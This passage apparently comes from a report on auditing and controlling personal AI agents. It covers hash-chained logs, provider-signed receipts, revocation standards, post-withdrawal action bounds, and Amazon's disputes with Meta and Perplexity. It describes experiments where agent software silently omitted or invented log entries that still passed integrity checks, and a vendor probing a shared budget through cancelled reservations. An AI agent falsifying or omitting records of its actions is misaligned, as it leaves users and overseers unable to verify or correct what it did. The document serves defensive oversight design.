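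Neither method helps if an entry was false or missing from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with aider, a programming agent. They added a hash chain to the record kept by the software around the model, then made that software keep a false record. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

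Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model made several at once, the software rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had records with gaps for this or one other reason, though each record appeared complete.

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

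Reading a record closely doesn't solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them:

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

### Comparing two parties' logs

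Dai and colleagues got much better results by comparing each record with a second log, which their test environment kept outside the agent's software. The comparison showed which entries were missing from the agent's record and which were invented. With rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

Their outside log covered the traffic between the agent's software and the model, which Maya can't observe when an agent runs on its vendor's servers. For her, the account provider is the natural choice to keep a second record. It can confirm that an event disappeared from her calendar, though not what the model wrote.

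Zhao proves why a second writer matters. Suppose vendor A's log shows one deletion with Maya's approval. Agent A may have done nothing else, or it may have made another deletion without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so even if it is signed, nobody can use it alone to confirm that agent A always asks before deleting.

Disproving the claim takes less evidence. It is enough to find one deletion by agent A in the calendar service's log and no approval for it in a complete approval log. If the approval log for that hour is missing, Maya can't tell whether the deletion was approved. In Zhao's invented example, a firm loses such a log while moving its storage, and Zhao treats the loss as a record-keeping fault, not as proof that nobody approved the email.

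### Receipts from the account provider

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it. Applied to agent A's deletion, it would work as follows:

1. Agent A's access token includes a public encryption key that belongs to Maya. The token's issuer has signed the token, so agent A can't substitute another key.
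2. Agent A presents the token and asks the calendar service to delete evt-88.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and reply. It encrypts the receipt for Maya and signs it with its own key.
4. The service publishes the receipt in a public log that nobody can alter without detection.
5. Maya finds the receipt with a hash of the token, checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

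Vendor A can't forge the receipt because it doesn't have the calendar service's signing key. But the receipt contains only a hash of the request, so Maya still needs vendor A's copy to find out which event the agent deleted. She can check that copy against the hash.

Most of the earlier receipt projects that Figuera reviews leave the signing key with the company that runs the agent. Signet is one exception, because the MCP server also signs. Figuera measured Sello's cryptographic operations but reports no use by real services, and acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

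The four methods detect different things:

| Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Changes to an entry by anyone without the key | Missing entries; false entries by the signer |
| Hash chain with an outside checkpoint | Changes and removals after the checkpoint | Entries that were false or missing from the start |
| Receipt from the account provider | A vendor's false account of a request | Services that issue no receipts; false receipts |
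| Comparison of two logs | Entries that only one party has | Events that neither party recorded |

Some actions would escape all four. If agent B read Maya's salary on one page and later typed it into a chat on another site, perhaps neither site would record where the number came from. If B deleted a calendar event in Maya's session and B's vendor recorded nothing, the only record would be the calendar service's entry, in her name.

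### The state of common formats

Developers can already follow a request through many programs using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for data about running software. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the agent, the conversation and the tool call. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* includes trace identifiers compatible with OpenTelemetry and the outcome of each policy decision. However, its agent identifier is only local, so two companies could use the same one for different agents.

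Kühlewind and Birkholz say existing trace formats would need additions for identity, delegation and permissions, and they list the relation to OpenTelemetry as an open question. Their proposal is an individual IETF draft from September 2026 that expires on 11 March 2027, and its field names are placeholders.

The draft that began as *AI-Auth* is further along. An IETF working group adopted a later version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and replaced it in September with a draft called AIMS. According to Zhao, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records but leaves each organisation to define the policy an auditor would check them against. Among smaller proposals, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) is a companion draft for signed evidence, and *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a single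 portable file for everything an agent does in one session. Munoz's draft expires on 19 January 2027 and Stone's on 18 September 2026.

Zhao reports that a formal logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, starting on 2 December 2027 for the first group. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so the requirement may not apply to one that books trains or buys coats. Zhao also notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

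### A record of Maya's agents is a record of Maya

A complete record would include Maya's job offer, her prescriptions, her rent and where she will be on Thursday, along with things other people told her in confidence. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that as agents take over more of a person's activities, information about the agents may also be information about the person. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because much of what they do passes through one company.

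A shared task identifier has the same drawback as a shared agent ID, because companies could use it to combine their logs about Maya. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest either using a different identifier at each service, if the services don't need to match records themselves, or encrypting the identifier for a chosen auditor.

Encrypting the contents still leaves some information exposed. A Sello receipt has a readable header with a hash of the token and an identifier for the service's key. An outsider who read the public log could therefore learn that somebody's agent used the same token at two services, though not what it did there. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge a similar leak in their design, where even an entry containing only a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time.

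Maya could also disclose only part of her record. If she disputes the charge for the coat, she could give the bank the three entries about the coat and only the hash, *H*(*e*), of every other entry. The bank could then recompute the chain and compare it with an earlier checkpoint to verify that the three entries are unchanged, without learning about her prescription. Her software would have to add random text to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise the bank could guess likely entries and test them against the hashes.

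The same property allows deletion. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps the rows and hashes, so the chain still passes its check. Maya could remove the job offer from her record this way, but then she couldn't use that entry to find out how the offer leaked.

Storing the record on Maya's computer would keep it away from the companies involved. Figuera describes one such system, by Jing Zhang, which logs agents' actions on hardware the owner controls. Maya's computer couldn't monitor agents A and C directly, so it would have to collect their entries from other companies. Those companies could encrypt the entries for her, as in Sello, but she would lose access to her past record if she lost her key.

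### Dashboards in open banking

Open banking offers a working precedent for showing people this kind of information. It lets customers share account data with outside companies or have those companies start payments. The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a Payment Services Regulation would require each bank to give customers a dashboard of the companies that have access. For each permission, the dashboard would show the company's name, the account, the purpose, how long the permission lasts and the categories of data. It would also keep showing withdrawn and expired permissions for two years.

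This lists only permissions. Maya could see that a budgeting agent may read her current account until March, but not that it had read her transactions forty times last night. Under Australia's Consumer Data Right, a bank's dashboard must also show what data the bank disclosed, when, and to which company.

Even the Australian dashboard records only the data that left the bank. If the budgeting agent passed Maya's balance to another company, the bank would have no record of it to show her. Each dashboard also covers only one bank's accounts, so a customer of three banks has three dashboards to check.

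## Withdrawing an agent's access everywhere

Maya has found out how the flat viewing disappeared and no longer wants agent A in her accounts, so she switches it off in vendor A's app. The agent stops taking on tasks, but its grants at her mail and calendar services may stay in place, and vendor A may still hold the tokens. Anyone who stole those tokens next month could read her mail.

Vendor A can use a standard OAuth request to ask a service to invalidate a token. But Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that the request covers only the token it names. Vendor A would have to revoke every token at every service, and Maya would have to check each account to see whether it had.

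She can instead remove agent A's access in her mail service's settings, which doesn't depend on vendor A. But if a different company runs her calendar, that company gets no notice, and agent A can still delete events there.

### What Maya has to cancel on each route

| How the agent gets in | What has to end | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Connector (agent A) | The grant at each account provider, with its refresh token and access tokens | If only the access token ends, the vendor can use the refresh token to get another |
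| Connector run by a third party | The agent's grant at the connector, and the connector's own grant at the mail service | The connector company keeps its access to the mailbox |
| Browser session (agent B) | The agent's permission to use the browser, and the session at each website | Maya gets logged out too |
| Stored password | The password, and every session that the agent opened with it | Other software that uses the password stops working |
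| Stored card (agent C) | The vendor's copy of the card details, or the card number itself | With a new number, Maya's subscriptions may fail |
| Gateway | The agent's access to the gateway | Older direct grants still work |

Removing an agent's grant may not end its access immediately. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares a token to a cached copy of a permission, which can go out of date. If the calendar service checks only a token's signature and expiry time, it will accept agent A's current token until it expires, even though the authorization server won't issue another.

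If agent B has used a remote browser, its session may also stay open after Maya logs out on her laptop, because the vendor's server holds its own cookie. To end that session, she would need the website's option to log out all devices, if it has one. A new password keeps agent B from logging in again, but the website may leave existing sessions open.

### The Shared Signals Framework

Maya may have to repeat these steps at a dozen companies. The Shared Signals Framework lets one service tell others that access has ended. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, call the sender a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. Suppose Maya uses one company's login for her calendar and several shops. If that company is the transmitter, withdrawing agent B's access could work like this:

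1. The calendar service fetches the login company's configuration, which lists its signing keys and delivery methods.
2. The calendar service sets up a stream of events. The login company can push events to it as they happen, or the calendar service can collect them at intervals.
3. Maya ends agent B's session at the login company.
4. The login company signs a message that identifies the event and the session, and sends a copy to each service that has a stream.
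5. The calendar service checks the message, finds the matching session and ends it.

With shortened names, the message might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login-company",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "jti": "event-204",
  "iat": 1791385200,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": { "format": "email", "email": "maya@example.com" },
    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "session-5521" }
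  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "reason_admin": { "en": "User withdrew agent B" }
    }
  }
}
```

The "session-revoked" event comes from a companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), and applies to every session that matches the description (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025). Without the "session" line, the message would cover all of Maya's sessions, including those on her phone. If agent B shares Maya's session, even the full message would log her out.

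The calendar service could follow the framework without ending agent B's session. A receiver must verify who sent the message, make its best effort to process everything that identifies the subject, and discard the message if it can't interpret a part that the transmitter has marked as critical. Beyond that, Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether to treat an event as information or as an order to act.

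South describes a more direct method called OpenID Provider Commands. The login company sends a service a command, such as "Unauthorize", to end an account's session. South still calls revocation largely unsolved for agents that pass their access on.

### Adoption and interoperability tests

The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved the framework, CAEP and a third specification as final in September 2025. Implementers tested them a month later at a conference in California. The OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) lists eight implementations, two of them from the security company SGNL. None was an AI agent, a bank or a shop. Okta's product and SGNL's CAEP Hub passed as both transmitter and receiver. The results list Google, Jamf and Omnissa only as transmitters.

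Receivers matter more to Maya because they have to cut agent B off. *Available in closed beta* (2025), a notice about Google Workspace, announced a receiver for business customers in September 2025 and gave ending sessions as its example. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page says that some of the largest cloud services use the framework, but the group making this claim also develops the framework.

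Two services can support the framework and still be unable to cancel one agent's access. Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber (2026), in *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0*, propose a minimum for every implementation. A service needs to support only one of three uses: ended sessions, changed credentials, or changes in a device's compliance with security rules. It has to recognise a person's email address or an account identifier, but it doesn't have to recognise an identifier for a single token, although the framework defines one. This minimum would cover an agent that has its own account identifier, but not one that shares Maya's.

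The profile isn't final either. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) reports that the working group decided on 15 September to revise the text and restart its reviews, which take 75 days in total. Approval before December therefore looks unlikely.

A break-in in August 2025 gives some idea of what faster signals could achieve. Attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers, and copied data from more than 700 organisations between 8 and 17 August. Kolhe (2026) recounts in *AI Security* that Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't hear about it until the 23rd. Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, blames the lack of coordinated revocation. A signal could have alerted Cloudflare three days sooner, but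 it wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the attackers had finished before Drift revoked anything.

### How much an agent can do after withdrawal

Let *v* be the agent's rate of action, *T* the time left on its token, *D* the delay until the account provider acts on a signal, and *k* the number of actions already under way. The number of actions after Maya withdraws access is then at most

*v* · min(*T*, *D*) + *k*.

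Suppose agent A acts once every ten seconds and has no action in progress. A token with 60 minutes left allows up to 360 more actions. If the calendar service acts on a signal within 30 seconds, the maximum falls to 3. Without a signal, the day-long sample token in the Cross App Access draft would allow up to 8,640 actions.

This bound assumes that the authorization server stops issuing tokens as soon as Maya withdraws access. If that server also has to wait for the signal, agent A could get a new 60-minute token just before the signal arrives. A calendar service that receives no signals would accept that token for the full hour, so agent A could take a total of 363 actions. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) therefore suggests allowing for the token's life plus the delay, not the shorter of the two.

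Limiting how many times a credential can be used caps the actions an agent can take after its access is withdrawn, however fast it works and however late the revocation signal arrives. If agent A's credential works 20 times, agent A can take at most 20 more actions. It then has to ask for a new credential, and the authorization server refuses.

Parakhin compared these methods in a simulation of an agent that took 100 actions per time step. After withdrawal, the agent took 6,000 actions with a token that lasted 60 steps, 500 with a signal that took 5 steps, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses. The first two figures are the rate multiplied by the time, and the third is the limit itself, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how real services would perform.

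The limit applies to each credential separately, so an agent with 20 uses at each of five services could still take 100 actions. As with single-use approvals, servers that accept the same credential have to share one count. Even three actions can do serious harm if they are bank transfers, so a payment credential might allow one use and a calendar-reading credential fifty.

### Agents that have passed access on

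Agents that received access from agent A, such as the scheduling agent D, may keep it after A's access is withdrawn, because token exchange leaves no lasting link between their tokens and A's.

Suppose agent C also uses D, to find times for deliveries, and D has passed its calendar access to agent E, which estimates travel times:

```
Maya → A → D → E
Maya → C → D
```

Maya now withdraws the link from A to D. Software that cancels D and everything after it would also stop C from scheduling deliveries, which she still wants it to do. If C had never used D, both D and E should lose access. But vendor A's system might cancel D and miss E, because E belongs to another company.

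VERA, one of the systems in the survey by Zhou and Zhang, calculates which agents should lose access:

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here *G* is the network of links and *e* is the link that Maya withdraws. "Reach" means all the agents connected to her by a chain of valid links, and the backslash means "without". *T* (not the token time from the earlier formula) contains every agent that had a valid chain to her before the withdrawal but has none after it. In the example *T* is empty because D still has a chain through C.

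If Maya withdraws A's and C's links to D together, both D and E lose access. The software has to calculate the effect of both withdrawals in one step, because either alone would leave D connected. Software that handled the two separately and combined the results would cut nobody off. When Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on random networks, it missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases.

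Liu and colleagues also replayed 500 runs of 25 agent workflows built with LangGraph. In 320 test withdrawals, an agent had another valid chain. VERA kept the agent connected in all 320 cases, while cancelling everything after the withdrawn link cut it off every time. In another 880 cases, the withdrawal should have affected an agent at a different company, and a method that stayed within one company missed some of those agents every time. VERA's perfect score is unsurprising, because the researchers used its formula to define the right answer. The test is more useful for showing how often the simpler methods differ from VERA, although the workflows were artificial.

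VERA needs every company in the chain to sign its links, so that the calendar service can check the result without consulting a central authority. It doesn't send notice of a withdrawal, which still requires something like the Shared Signals Framework. It also treats any one valid chain as sufficient. That suits Maya if she has only stopped using A, but if she thinks an attacker controls D, she has to cancel D itself.

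### Removing an agent's identity

An agent without valid credentials may still have a registration that lets it obtain new ones. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity and everything attached to it. Employers already use a protocol called SCIM to create and remove staff accounts across many applications. An experimental extension would do the same for agents. When an employer deleted an agent, the employer's identity provider would send connected services a request to remove the agent from their access lists.

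*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an agent's identity four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. A retired agent can't act, but its records remain, so if Maya finds an entry by "a-3" in the shared record, she can still look up which agent that was. Suspension would let her stop agent C while she looks into a strange charge, without having to set it up again if the charge turns out to be hers.

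At home, Maya has no identity provider that covers all her accounts. She can delete an agent at its vendor, but the other companies would need a reason to accept and act on that vendor's message.

### Stopping future actions and undoing past ones

The *k* in the bound can be large. Suppose agent A has scheduled 40 emails for Friday, and Maya revokes its grant on Thursday. The mail service has already accepted the emails and may send them without checking the token again. A forwarding rule that agent A created could keep copying her mail to another address for years.

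Zhu and Wang describe how a controller could cancel a task, revoke its token and confirm that the program has stopped, yet easily miss a job in another company's queue that can still go ahead. They propose that each service block old requests at the point where they would take effect, then report what it had already accepted. The overall result is "stopped" only if every service can account for its part. If one doesn't answer, the result is "unknown", however long the controller waits.

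In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in all three runs where the only step taken was to cancel the task or withdraw its authority at the source. The action failed when the service also blocked old requests. The tests used no real outside services, and the method can't confirm that access has been withdrawn at a service that offers no way to check.

Even a complete stop doesn't reverse anything. What Maya can still do depends on how far the action has gone, as Zhou and Zhang point out:

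| State of the action | Effect of withdrawing access | What Maya can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet requested | Prevents it | Nothing more needed |
| Waiting at the account provider | May have no effect | Cancel it there |
| Requested, with an unknown outcome | Prevents a retry | Ask the shop or bank what happened |
| Completed purchase | None | Return the coat for a refund |
| Information sent to someone | None | Ask the recipient to delete it |

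Withdrawal can also leave a job half done. If agent A moves a meeting by deleting the old entry and then creating a new one, and Maya withdraws its access between the two steps, the meeting disappears from her calendar. Agent A can no longer put it back, so she has to find the deletion in her record and restore the entry herself.

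## Who would run the shared gate and record, and why others would trust them

Whoever ran Maya's shared gate could refuse any purchase her agents sent through it, and would learn about her job offer, her rent and her prescriptions. A real operator would also have its own business to protect, so Maya, her agents' vendors and her account providers would each need reasons to trust it.

Maya has to trust the operator to apply her rules as she set them and not to use her data for anything else. She also has to trust it to do the same in five years, when it holds a long record of her life.

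Vendor C has to trust the operator not to use the gate against it. If vendor B ran the gate, it could hold up agent C's purchases until the coat sold out, or add an alarming note to each of agent C's approval requests. Vendor B would also learn which shops agent C uses, what people ask it to buy and how often its purchases fail.

A gate that hides one vendor's purchases from the others can still reveal them by accepting or refusing requests. Suppose vendor C wants to know how much of Maya's $600 is available. Its software asks to reserve $300, then $450 or $150 depending on the answer, and cancels every reservation it gets. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so ten requests are enough to find any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $600 (2¹⁰ is 1,024). By repeating this through the day, vendor C could work out what agent B spent and when. The operator would have to limit cancelled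 reservations, or at least notice them.

The account provider has to trust what agents and the gate report to it. If a shop receives a message that Maya approved a coat purchase, a signature from her phone can prove that she did. But no signature can prove that an agent reported everything it did, or that the gate treated agents B and C alike. On those points, the other parties have to rely on the operator's incentives. Amazon's disputes with Meta and Perplexity are the best evidence of those incentives in practice.

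### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Amazon began to block it on the evening of Sunday 20 September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Customers who sent Muse to the store got a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

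In its public statement, Amazon argued that an application that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decision on whether to take part. It compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has the same obligation to restaurants. Amazon's complaints to reporters were more specific:

- Meta never told Amazon that Muse would use the store.
- Muse doesn't identify itself while it browses.
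- Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials.
- Muse scrapes account data.
- Agents bypass the store's personalised pages, so customers see products that ignore their own shopping history.

Constantin reports that Meta did not respond when three news organisations asked about the block. At launch, Meta had already addressed the complaint about credentials. According to its *Introducing Muse* (2026), passwords and payment details go into secure storage, and Muse can use them without seeing them.

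Amazon objects that Meta's system keeps Amazon customers' passwords, and Meta replies that the agent can't read them. They could both be right. Keeping the password from the model protects Maya if a hostile web page takes over the agent, but a computer run by another company still holds the password to her Amazon account.

Meta describes several other safeguards for Muse. Each user's agent runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but apart from Muse. It has to approve everything Muse sends to the internet, and it asks the user when necessary. For purchases, SiliconANGLE reports that the payment company Stripe issues a single-use card number through its Link service. Meta also keeps a full audit trail of what the agent did, according to Techlicious. Fast Company Middle East reports that a version due later in 2026 will encrypt the whole machine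 with a key that the user holds and Meta doesn't.

Sentinel is stricter than most of the vendor gates described earlier because it covers all of Muse's traffic. But like them, it covers only its own vendor's agent.

None of these safeguards addresses the complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself. Meta could have Muse sign its web requests, but that would also make Muse easier to block. Amazon has a commercial reason to block Muse, since it offers its own shopping assistants, Alexa and Rufus. Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but it would have this commercial reason even if Muse were perfectly safe.

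### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is older and has reached the courts. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

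Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store during the case. The judge found that the Assistant probably needed Amazon's permission even if customers had given theirs, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western US, put the order on hold the following week, before it took full effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

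On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The customer asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. Her own browser sends the requests to Amazon.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The court read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the Assistant as a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, it was the customer who accessed the store. The judges also worried that a broader reading could make customers criminals for using an AI browser.

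The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two laws, on these facts, and so could not keep a temporary ban. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, as quoted by Ropes & Gray. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. Some news reports made the ruling sound broader. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), for example, describes it as allowing Perplexity to shop on Amazon for users.

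Such terms can matter a great deal. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ Labs didn't break the CFAA by collecting public data from LinkedIn. Later that year the lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon tells Muse users in a notice that its customers have agreed to its conditions. If Maya sends an agent there anyway, she may be the one who breaks the agreement.

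Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, the day after it began to block Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was about which computers contacted Amazon, the accusation bears on the fact that the ruling depends on.

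At a hearing on 20 November in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon continue with claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

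Perplexity argues that Amazon is protecting its advertising. It said AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the August ruling because large companies often use the CFAA to bully newcomers. Amazon says the Assistant puts its customers' accounts at risk.

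The ruling may not protect Muse. Comet's requests come from the customer's computer, but Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machine contacts Amazon directly. Ropes & Gray warn that such designs could lead to a different result. A shared gateway that held Maya's credentials and acted from its own servers would have the same problem. Its operator would also have to consider an older Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held that a website could withdraw an outside company's access even though users had given that company their passwords.

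### The right to delegate an account

Maya may buy a coat on Amazon herself. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is an economic analysis of whether she may have an agent buy it for her. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke that authority, and the agent, acting as her representative, may do only what she may do herself. The right would not let an agent scrape the site, get around security checks or ignore limits on how many requests it sends.

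They argue that without such a right, vendors would invest less. Vendor C has to spend money to make its agent work well with a particular shop. Once it has, the shop can threaten to block the agent and demand a share of the benefit. Vendor C expects this and spends less in the first place, a problem economists call hold-up.

Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, which gives each party the amount it adds, averaged across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Maya, vendor C and the shop together create a benefit of $60 a year, and that no smaller group can create any because the shop can block the agent. Each party is equally necessary, so each gets $20. If Maya has a right to use the agent, she and vendor C can create $45 without the shop's cooperation, and the shares become $27.50 each for Maya and vendor C and $5 for the shop.

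Now vendor C can make an improvement that costs $5 and adds $12 to the benefit. If the shop can block the agent, vendor C gets a third of the $12, or $4, so it doesn't make the improvement. If Maya has the right to delegate, the improvement adds $12 whether or not the shop cooperates, so vendor C gets half of the $12, or $6, and makes the improvement.

The account provider has reasons to refuse that are unrelated to bargaining. Automated use can increase the load on its servers and make fraud harder to detect, because the provider can no longer tell a thief's script from a customer's agent. It can also expose other people's data. Maya can let an agent read her mailbox, but the recruiter who wrote to her in confidence never agreed to that. Zhang and Xu accept these points. An agent's vendor doesn't bear all of these harms, so an unconditional right to delegate would lead it to spend too little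 on safety.

Zhang and Xu therefore propose a compromise called certified delegation. An agent that meets a standard gets protected access, and the account provider can't refuse it just because it is a machine. The provider may still block any agent that fails the standard, which would cover the user's authorization, revocation, audit records, request limits and how much data the agent takes. In the paper's simulations, this does better than giving either side full control, but Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and don't claim to have measured any real dispute. In their model, the preferred rule shifts towards the provider where other people's privacy or the security of the system matters most.

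Certification would help a shared gate because agents would gain access by identifying themselves, whereas now they may lose access by doing so. But a standard that tests each agent separately would not enforce a limit that applies to all the agents together.

### Five possible operators

| Operator | Maya's data | Rival agent vendors | Account providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account provider | Already holds part of it, and would gain the rest | Risk exclusion if it sells agents too | Trusts its own records; others may not |
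| Agent vendor | Would learn what she does with every other agent | Would depend on a direct competitor | Have to trust a company whose own agent is under review |
| Device maker | Could keep much of it on her device | Risk exclusion if it sells agents too | Get little proof from a device they don't control |
| Employer | Would learn about her private life | Have little to fear, since few employers sell agents | Already accept its login system for work |
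| Independent body | Depends on its duties and who pays it | Have the least to fear | Have no reason yet to accept it |

**Account providers** differ more than the table suggests. Amazon runs a shop and sells shopping assistants, so it may lose advertising revenue or a customer with each outside agent it lets in. A bank that sells no shopping agent has less to gain from blocking one. Its limits on Maya's card would also apply equally to every agent.

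**An agent vendor** has the skills to run the shared gate and often the infrastructure. Meta already runs a gate that reviews all of one agent's traffic. But The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* points out that Meta can revoke its privacy commitments and earns most of its revenue from knowing what people want. For another product, a Mac app for small businesses, Meta's privacy policy allows it to use shared data to train AI and target advertisements, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). In 2011 Meta, then called Facebook, settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had repeatedly made public information it told users they could keep private.

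There are doubts about Perplexity as well as Meta. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature* reports that in November 2026 two users brought a proposed class action accusing the company of recording the addresses of websites they visited in Comet after they had switched the collection off. These are allegations, but a gate operator would hold much more than web addresses.

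Meta plans encryption for Muse with a key that only the user holds. If it works as described, the operator couldn't read Maya's record even if it changed its policy. But vendor C would still depend on a competitor's software to let its purchases through.

**A device maker** can keep rules and records on Maya's own laptop or phone, so she wouldn't have to send them to anyone. But the main device makers also sell agents. Microsoft, for example, makes Windows and sells Copilot.

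**An employer** is the easiest operator for vendors to accept because it buys agents from several of them, wants those agents to work together and can threaten to stop buying. It is probably the best operator available for Maya's work accounts. But she is unlikely to want it to read emails from recruiters, and its rules exist to protect the company.

**An independent body** would have no agent or shop of its own to favour. Loyal Agents, an initiative of the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports and Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, explores the idea that an agent should owe loyalty to the consumer it acts for. A gate operator could accept a similar duty in its contract with Maya, much as a trustee must manage money in the beneficiary's interest. The contract would have to rule out selling her data, taking payments from vendors for faster approval, and changing these terms without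 her agreement.

Unlike Amazon, such a body couldn't make a shop accept its decisions, and it would need a source of income. Maya may not want to pay for a service that mainly refuses requests. If vendors paid instead, the largest would have influence over it. It would also attract attackers, since one break-in could expose thousands of people's accounts.

Dividing the work would reduce how much anyone has to trust a single operator. An independent body could hold Maya's rules and the running total of her spending but not her passwords. Her bank could cap the total on her card, her device could prompt her for approval, and each vendor could receive only a yes or a no. A corrupt operator could then stop an agent from buying the coat but couldn't buy one itself. A payment service that agents B and C both used, such as Link, could keep the running total in place of the independent body.

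### Controls that need agreement between companies

Any such division requires companies to cooperate, and some controls require more cooperation than others. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, sort systems of agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The first two columns below give their tiers, and the third applies them to controls from Maya's case.

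| Tier | Who governs the agents | Controls that become possible |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | One login route, a ban on direct grants, one list of agents |
| Federated | Several organisations follow agreed rules | One reserved budget, a common request format, shared task identifiers, binding revocation signals |
| Open | No central authority | Signed web requests and agent IDs that strangers can check |

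An employer can introduce the controls in the first row on its own. The controls in the second row need a contract or a common standard, because a budget shared by agents B and C fails if vendor C doesn't reserve money before it pays. The controls in the third row work only if many websites and vendors adopt them, though no one is in charge.

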